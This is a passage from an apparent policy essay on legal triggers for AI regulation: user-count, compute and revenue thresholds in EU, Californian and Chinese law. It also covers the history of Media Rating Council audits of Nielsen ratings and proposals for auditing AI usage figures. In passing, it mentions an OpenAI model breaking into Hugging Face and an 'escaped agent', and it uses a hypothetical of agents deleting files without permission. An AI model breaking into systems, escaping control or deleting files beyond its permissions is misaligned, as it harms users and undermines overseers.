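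| California AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | The developer, with no duty to publish | State, city and county lawyers, through the courts | None for the count itself; $5,000 a day for each breach of the disclosure duties |
| China's rules on human-like chat services | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | The service, which reports to the regulator | Provincial regulators, with checks by app stores | No separate penalty; fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan for serious breaches |

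Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market. This does not trigger duties automatically, because market impact is one of several factors the Commission weighs in deciding whether a model poses "systemic risk". The threshold is low, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses. The Act does not define a registered business user, or settle whether the customers of a software company that builds on the model count too. A business that registered once and never returned presumably counts, because the model only has to be available to it. Businesses that download an open-weight model may not register with anyone, so even a very popular model could have no registered users to count.

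California's law, in force since August 2026, requires the makers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million visitors to mark AI-made content and offer a free tool for detecting it. The generator must be publicly accessible in California, but the law does not specify whether the visitors must be there too. Visitor counts may also contain the errors that Comscore found in website counts. With 2.5 cookies per computer, 400,000 computers would look like a million visitors. The law does not penalize a miscount itself, but a developer that wrongly believes it is below the threshold would owe about $1.8 million in daily penalties after a year of a single continuing breach. From 2027, the state will also require online platforms with more than 2 million monthly users to show people whether content carries such marks.

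### China's threshold for emotional chat

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply only to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they do not involve such interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the full text.

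Because China's rules target one type of use, the threshold can be very low. A hundred thousand monthly users is about 0.007% of China's population, whereas the DSA's threshold is 10% of the EU's. The companionship app with 500,000 users imagined earlier would be well above China's threshold but far below the EU's.

A service must assess its safety and report to the provincial regulator when it launches, and again when it reaches either threshold, so a miscount delays the second assessment but does not exempt the service from the first. Using two measures also makes the second assessment harder to avoid, because deleting dormant accounts lowers the number of registered users but not the number of monthly users. A service reaches the monthly threshold first if more than a tenth of its registered users are active.

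The assessment must cover how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages, and how the company recognises and helps users in a crisis. This information is much closer than a user count alone to the exposure data needed to calculate incident rates. The reports go to regulators, but the rules do not require anyone to publish them.

Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a company on site. App stores must check that a service has done its assessment, and must refuse or remove services that break the rules. The risk of losing access to app stores is probably a stronger incentive than the fines, which reach the maximum of 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) only when a breach has harmed someone's life or health.

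General-purpose chatbots raise the same problem as Zalando. If 2% of a chatbot's 10 million users treat it as a companion, 200,000 people use it in the way the rules cover. The rules do not specify whether to count those 200,000 or all 10 million, or what happens if the company cannot tell these users apart. Both numbers are above the monthly threshold here. With 2 million users, however, the smaller number would be 40,000, which is below the threshold, so the choice of number would determine whether the service has to do another assessment.

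### Computing power and revenue

Lawmakers can avoid counting users by using the computing power that went into training a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers of models above 10²⁶. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's threshold. Training it on 4 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.

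A developer can work out how much computing power went into training a model before anyone uses it. Duties triggered by computing power can therefore apply to open-weight models and to models that a company uses only internally, neither of which would appear in a count of users. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased. For dangers that a single user or an escaped agent could cause, computing power is a better trigger than the number of users.

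A training-compute threshold is a poor trigger for harms that depend on how people use a model. A chatbot for tax advice and one for companionship could run on the same model, so the training compute would be the same for both. Better training methods also weaken the threshold over time. If they halved the operations needed for a given level of ability each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations would need only 2.5 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the law would no longer presume that it poses a systemic risk.

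Accountants already audit revenue, which is an advantage of using it as a threshold. SB 53 places extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts small firms that could not afford to comply. But whether a developer exceeds the threshold can depend on how it reports sales. If customers pay $600 million through resellers that keep a fifth, the developer is over the threshold if it reports the gross amount, but not if it reports the $480 million it receives. A revenue threshold also misses free services with huge audiences, and a high price can make a service with few users look more important than it is.

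California's 2025 law on companion chatbots applies to operators of any size, so it covers small services with dangerous uses. From July 2027, operators must report how many times a year they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users they had, so the state will be unable to calculate the number of referrals per user.

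## Independent audits of usage figures

A law that applies only to companies with more than a certain number of users works only if someone can check each company's count. American broadcasters and advertisers had a similar problem with audience ratings, and since 1964 they have relied on audits organised by the body now called the Media Rating Council. Its record is the best available evidence of what audits of AI usage could achieve.

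### From complaints to audits

Broadcasters first tried to test the ratings themselves. In July 1950 Stanley Breyer, who managed a San Francisco radio station, took out a full-page advertisement in a trade magazine to propose a test of two rival ratings firms. A broadcasters' committee designed a $140,000 study, but it was never carried out (Beville, 1988, *Audience Ratings*). A plan by the Advertising Research Foundation also failed. Complaints about the ratings then reached Congress. A scandal over rigged television quiz shows added to these complaints, because the producers testified that they had needed to rig the shows to get high ratings.

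In March 1960 Oren Harris, chairman of the House commerce committee, asked the American Statistical Association to review the ratings firms' methods. The association's committee, led by William Madow, reported early in 1961. Beville counts the review among the studies that found small samples adequate, and adds that it called for more testing of the methods. *Television and radio program ratings and measurements* (1961), a bibliography, recommended the report but warned that all of it was highly technical. *Washington Week* (1961), in the trade magazine Sponsor, described the report as technical enough to discourage any lawmaker, and said Harris planned no investigation of the firms.

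The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was meanwhile comparing what the firms did with what they claimed to do. In December 1962 Nielsen, Pulse and the American Research Bureau (ARB) signed consent agreements in which they promised to stop misrepresenting their accuracy. Television Digest (1963) traced the agreements to earlier Senate hearings, whose findings had gone to the FTC. Broadcasting (1963) printed the FTC's complaints, including these:

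- Pulse raised its figures for sets in use by 20% in the morning and 40% later in the day, without research to justify either adjustment.
- Nielsen presented its radio data as complete but did not measure portable or transistor radios.
- Neither Nielsen nor ARB disclosed how many people had refused to take part.

Madow's statisticians could have approved the sample sizes without finding any of this. Someone can discover an undisclosed 40% adjustment only by comparing the published method with the work actually done.

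Harris changed course, and his subcommittee opened hearings in March 1963. The hearings ran on and off until September 1964 and filled 1,714 pages. The main target was Nielsen, which according to Time received 90% of spending on national ratings. Gale Metzger, who worked at Nielsen at the time, told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2005 that clients had been incensed to learn about procedures they had never heard of.

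During the hearings, the broadcasters' trade association proposed a council to audit and accredit ratings services. The council adopted its first standards in March 1964, and in July the Justice Department found no breach of antitrust law in its procedures. In its final report, in January 1966, the subcommittee decided against a statute, at least for now. It expected a law to burden the government and doubted that one would achieve more than effective regulation by the industry. It also wanted Congress to keep watching, because it did not expect ratings firms to regulate themselves.

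The subcommittee gave its own investigation most of the credit for recent improvements in ratings. That claim was self-serving but plausible, since the industry's two earlier attempts to improve them, made without pressure from Congress, had failed.

### How the council audits a ratings company

The Media Rating Council's members are broadcasters, publishers, advertisers and advertising agencies. Companies that produce ratings cannot join. Accreditation is voluntary, but according to the council's *Audit and Accreditation Process*, a company that wants it must supply complete information, meet the council's standards, submit to an audit every year and pay the costs.

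The Media Rating Council's *Minimum Standards For Media Rating Research* cover how a ratings company works and what it discloses. For example, the company must be able to defend its weighting with evidence, and in each ratings report it must disclose known errors and biases that could significantly affect the results. The standards set no maximum error, so a service with a wide margin of error can be accredited if it tells customers how wide the margin is. The council does, however, consider whether response rates and similar measures are reasonable.

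An accounting firm audits how the ratings company recruits its sample, whether the meters work and how the company processes the data. *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (Ivie, 2009) describes audit reports of up to 400 pages. The ratings company comments on the findings, a committee of members reviews them and votes, and the board makes the final decision. Many committee members buy or sell advertising based on the audited numbers. A member with a vested interest in a particular case may join the discussion but not the vote. The reports are confidential, so the public normally learns only the decision. Customers also get the disclosures about methods that the standards require.

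Having the audited company pay creates a conflict of interest. The council reduces it by hiring the accountants itself, so they do not depend on the ratings company for the contract. The cost is also small. In the mid-1980s the whole auditing system cost about $500,000 a year, according to Beville, or about 0.3% of the more than $160 million that customers spent on ratings. But the ratings company decides when an audit takes place, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

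### Ratings on sale before the audit

When Nielsen introduced its Local People Meter in Boston, the council denied it accreditation. Nielsen kept selling the ratings there while it fixed the problems, and won accreditation about nine months after the first audit. The council's television committee then asked it to launch in other cities only after accreditation. The dates that George Ivie, the council's head, gave the Senate Commerce Committee show how Nielsen responded:

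| City | Launch | First accreditation | Time on sale without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 June 2004 | 29 October 2004 (conditional) | 21 weeks |
| Los Angeles | 8 July 2004 | 19 August 2004 (conditional) | 6 weeks |
| Chicago | 5 August 2004 | 1 October 2004 (conditional) | 8 weeks |
| San Francisco | 30 September 2004 | March 2005 (conditional) | about 23 weeks |
| Philadelphia and Washington | 30 June 2005 | none by late July 2005 | at least 4 weeks |

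A week before the New York launch, the committee voted to withhold accreditation. Nielsen launched in Chicago and San Francisco before the auditors had finished or even started. On 28 June 2005, the council's board passed a resolution recommending an audit before any further launch, but Nielsen went ahead in Philadelphia and Washington two days later.

Customers did not always understand the council's decisions. By the time of the 2005 hearing, the New York service had held conditional accreditation, and the right to display the council's logo, for nine months. Yet Patrick Mullen of Tribune Broadcasting and Kathy Crawford of the agency MindShare, who took opposite sides at the hearing, both told senators that the service had no accreditation.

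### The FAIR Ratings Act

Senator Conrad Burns's FAIR Ratings Act would have required companies to get the council's accreditation before selling a new ratings service. It gave no role to a government agency. Burns argued that customers of the only national television ratings company could not switch to a competitor, and that the council needed "some teeth". Mullen supported the bill because Nielsen had refused both a delay and mediation.

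Susan Whiting, Nielsen's chief executive, replied that the bill would slow innovation and protect Nielsen from competition, because a new company would have to run an expensive service without income while council members debated. Metzger disagreed, testifying that Nielsen innovated only when a rival threatened it. Nielsen introduced national people meters in 1987, after the British company AGB tried to enter the market. It announced another meter in 1995, while Metzger's own firm was developing a competing system. By 2005, with that competitor gone, Nielsen had only begun to install the meter. The dates support Metzger's claim, although he was not neutral, since his former firm had lost to Nielsen.

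Crawford's main objection was to how votes were distributed. Large media companies had up to four or five votes each, through their networks and stations, while an agency or advertiser had one. Five or six companies could therefore block a meter that lowered their ratings. Mullen answered that no member had ever used the council for private gain. This was weak reassurance, because a broadcaster would have much more to gain from its vote if that vote could keep a new meter off the market.

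Crawford also warned that a new service could sit idle for a year or more. The table suggests a shorter wait. If the audits had taken place on the same dates, the bill would have delayed the four launches of 2004 by six to 23 weeks. But a power to block launches would have given opponents more reason to prolong the process.

The council had not asked for the bill and worried about antitrust and liability. Ivie wanted an audit and figures on the expected effect before each launch, without a ban on unaccredited services. Ivie's proposal was the best of them, because customers would learn about defects in time and a new competitor could still start earning money.

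Congress did not pass the bill. Nielsen promised not to launch any future commercial service without an audit, and the council adopted a voluntary code of conduct in December 2008. The same dispute soon arose with Arbitron, which by March 2009 was selling radio ratings from portable meters in some cities without accreditation. Ivie explained the council's procedures to a House committee in December 2009.

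### The suspension of 2021

The council imposed a much stronger sanction after Nielsen's undercount during the pandemic. In August 2021 Nielsen asked for a voluntary pause in its accreditation while it repaired its panels. The council replied that the problems were "deep-rooted, ongoing" and suspended accreditation for both its national and local services, according to TV Tech's *MRC Suspends Accreditation of Nielsen’s National Television Service*.

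The networks' trade association, whose members had lost revenue, had lobbied for suspension. Advertisers and agencies also sit on the council's board, which Ivie said was strongly unified. An undercount makes advertising cheaper, so these buyers had voted against their short-term interest. Their support is decent evidence that members were judging the measurement rather than siding with the networks.

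Tully found that by February 2022 the sanction had not cost Nielsen significant business from any major customer. The networks and agencies needed a shared number for setting prices, and Nielsen's was the one they had, though NBCUniversal was looking at alternatives. The council restored the national service's accreditation in 2023.

Customers cannot rely on a yearly audit to catch a fault quickly. If a fault begins the week after an audit, almost a year can pass before the accountants return.

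### What the audits achieved

The audits have done more to improve services than to keep bad ones off the market. In New York, Nielsen got conditional accreditation only after it reduced the share of homes with unusable data and submitted a credible plan to correct its records of panel members' race. The council's 2025 request for independent universe estimates also led Nielsen to replace figures drawn from its own panels.

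Beville lists earlier gains: more accurate interviewing, fuller descriptions of methods, better estimates of sampling error and far less opportunity to tamper with results. He directed the council for ten years, so he had reason to think well of it, but people whose work had been audited agreed with him. Ceril Shagrin, Nielsen's first director of quality assurance, told senators that the audits had made Nielsen a better company, and Metzger said they had made his own work better.

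The audit process depended on the company wanting the accreditation logo. Nielsen's service for Hispanic viewers in Los Angeles failed twice to win accreditation, in 2000 and 2001. Nielsen then left the process without addressing the findings and kept selling the ratings.

### What exists for AI

No body like the council audits AI usage figures. The closest thing to a regular outside review is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Wan and colleagues found that usage is among the subjects companies disclose least. They contacted 23 companies in 2025 and scored 13. Six of the 13 did not prepare a report on their own practices, so the researchers collected the information themselves.

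The three highest scores went to companies that sell mainly to businesses, led by IBM with 95 out of 100. Midjourney and xAI each got 14. Business customers may demand more information than consumers do, which would fit the history of television ratings. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it scored near the middle, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

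The index measures disclosure rather than accuracy, so a company that published a clear but wrong count of its users could get the same credit as one that published a correct count.

The EU's Digital Services Act, under which ChatGPT has been designated, will require yearly independent audits, with the new duties starting in January 2027. The audits cover the Act's main obligations, including publishing the number of users, so an outside firm should have to examine OpenAI's count of people who search with ChatGPT. OpenAI will have to publish the audit report, although it may remove confidential details. That is more openness than the Media Rating Council requires, but OpenAI will choose its own auditor as well as pay for it.

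Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that researchers will get access to data in two ways. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study risks to society. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can collect publicly accessible data from the service, but this will help little with measuring usage because conversations are private. A vetted researcher could request much more useful data, such as the number of people who discuss self-harm with ChatGPT each month, though OpenAI might object that the designation covers only search.

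Proposals for outside checks, such as those from Lin and colleagues and from Brookings, mostly leave the details open. Accountants already offer a suitable kind of check, called assurance, which many companies buy for their carbon emissions figures. In "limited" assurance, the accountant reports that restricted checks found nothing wrong, while "reasonable" assurance involves enough testing to state that the figure is correct in all important respects. Only reasonable assurance would be much use for a company close to a legal threshold.

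### What an auditor of AI usage would check

Much of the Media Rating Council's rulebook could apply to AI companies with small changes:

| Rule for ratings companies | Possible rule for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Report how many homes the company selected and how many gave usable data | Report how many active accounts the records contain and how many the company removed, by reason |
| Announce a change of method in advance and estimate its effect | Publish old and new figures together when a definition or classifier changes |
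| Keep original data for at least 11 months, including records of refusals | Keep records of activity, without the text of messages, for at least as long |
| Keep a record of every published error for two years | The same |
| Keep broadcasters' employees out of the sample | Count the company's own staff and test accounts separately |
| Label unaccredited reports clearly | Label figures that the audit did not cover |

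An auditor would first read the written definition of an active user, check that the company's software follows it, and calculate the count under other reasonable definitions. The invented company described earlier could report anything from 88 million to 205 million weekly users, depending on the definition. An audit that approved the higher figure would be useful only if it also gave the lower one.

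The auditor could also test the company's filters for duplicates and bots, using accounts whose owners are known. Suppose the auditor secretly sets up 200 pairs of accounts, each pair used by one person, and the company's system merges 120 of the pairs, or 60%. If the system merged 9 million duplicate accounts in all, there were probably about 15 million, and 6 million are still in the count. With a sample of only 200 pairs, the number remaining could plausibly be from about 4 million to 8 million. The estimate also assumes that the auditor's accounts are as hard to match as real ones. The same kind of test would work for bots and AI agents, though the auditor should count agents separately instead of discarding them.

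The auditor would then repeat the count from the raw logs with independently written software, using only a small sample of accounts. If a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, sampling one account in 10,000 gives about 120,000 active accounts, enough to estimate the total to within 0.6%.

An auditor who only recounts the logs will miss activity that was never logged, which is the problem Nielsen's broken meters caused. To check for missing activity, the auditor could send test messages through every version of the app and look for them in the logs. If all 300 test messages from one version appear, that version's true loss rate is unlikely to be above 1%, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 300).

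Classifiers need a different test, in which the auditor has experts label a held-out sample, meaning conversations that the company did not use to build or adjust the classifier. It is hard to estimate how many cases the classifier misses. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million users discuss suicidal planning and the classifier finds 1,200 of them. Suppose that 250 of the 300 missed users are among the 20,000 whom the classifier came closest to flagging. Experts who read the conversations of 4,000 of those 20,000 would find about 50 cases, enough to estimate the 250 reasonably well.

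The other 50 are scattered among nearly 980,000 users. Experts who checked 4,000 of these users would probably find none, but that result would be consistent with as many as 730 missed cases. The auditor could conclude only that the true share is between about 0.15% and 0.22%. Companies should publish such a figure as a range.

Finally, the auditor would examine how the company dealt with past errors. The Media Rating Council requires ratings companies to record each error's size, cause and duration, how they corrected it, and what they told customers or why they told them nothing. An AI company's auditor could use such a record to see whether staff correct errors that inflate a figure as quickly as errors that reduce it. The auditor should also check that the company restated its old figures, since correcting only the latest one creates a false trend.

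### Privacy and trade secrets

Privacy is a serious objection to only one of these checks. To check definitions, duplicates, recounts and corrections, the auditor needs records of which account was active and when, but not what anyone wrote. The auditor could do most of this work with scrambled account numbers.

Testing a classifier requires someone to read conversations. Ratings companies may reveal panel members' identities to the council's auditors, but panel members agreed to take part in research, and someone who tells a chatbot about an overdose did not. A company could ask users for permission, but the sample would then have the same nonresponse bias as a tracking panel. A better compromise is to have a few clinicians read a random sample inside the company's systems, with names removed, and take away only the totals. This still intrudes on users' privacy, which seems justified for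 figures that governments use to judge a danger to life, but much less so for figures on everyday uses such as recipe requests.

Companies also need to protect their methods, since publishing their rules for detecting bots would help bot operators evade them. The council handles this with confidentiality agreements, which sometimes fail. Someone apparently leaked findings from the Los Angeles audit to the *Los Angeles Times*, and the council tightened its rules on who could see reports. Metzger thought that every client should be able to read the full audit. For AI companies, the auditor could keep the detection rules secret and publish the definitions, the error rates and the size of each correction, which wouldn't help a competitor much.

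### Who pays and who cares

Large providers should be able to afford audits, but independence is harder to secure. The Audit Bureau of Circulations, founded in 1914 to check newspaper and magazine sales, employs its own auditors and charges publishers for their work. When Beville described it, buyers had a majority on its board, with 18 representatives of advertisers and agencies and 14 of publishers. In 1984 the ratings council's members were all on the selling side, and the advertisers' and agencies' associations had only observers on its board.

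A body that depends on the companies it measures can also lose their support. In the 1940s American broadcasters set up a bureau to survey the reach of radio stations. Its first survey went well, but the second failed because some stations disliked their earlier results and others liked theirs too much to want new ones. AI companies could abandon a voluntary auditor for either reason.

An AI auditor would also lack the sustained pressure that advertisers put on Nielsen, though this is starting to change. OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT and announced their expansion across Europe in the summer of 2026. Advertisers will want proof that people, not bots, see their ads, and the Media Rating Council already has accounting firms audit online ad counts. The first audits of AI usage may therefore come from the advertising business. But advertisers have little reason to pay for counts of agent tasks,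 API use or conversations about suicide. Insurers would care about some of these counts, though only where they cover the harm.

Where no customer demands an audit, regulators could encourage one by interpreting unaudited figures against the company. The EU's General Court did something similar when it let the European Commission count all 83 million of Zalando's users because the company could not distinguish which ones should count. Suppose an AI company reports 100 cases in which agents deleted files without permission, out of 1 billion tasks. If the number of tasks is unaudited and could plausibly be as low as 400 million, the regulator could use the lower number. The company's incident rate would then be 2.5 times as high, which would give it a good reason to pay for an audit.
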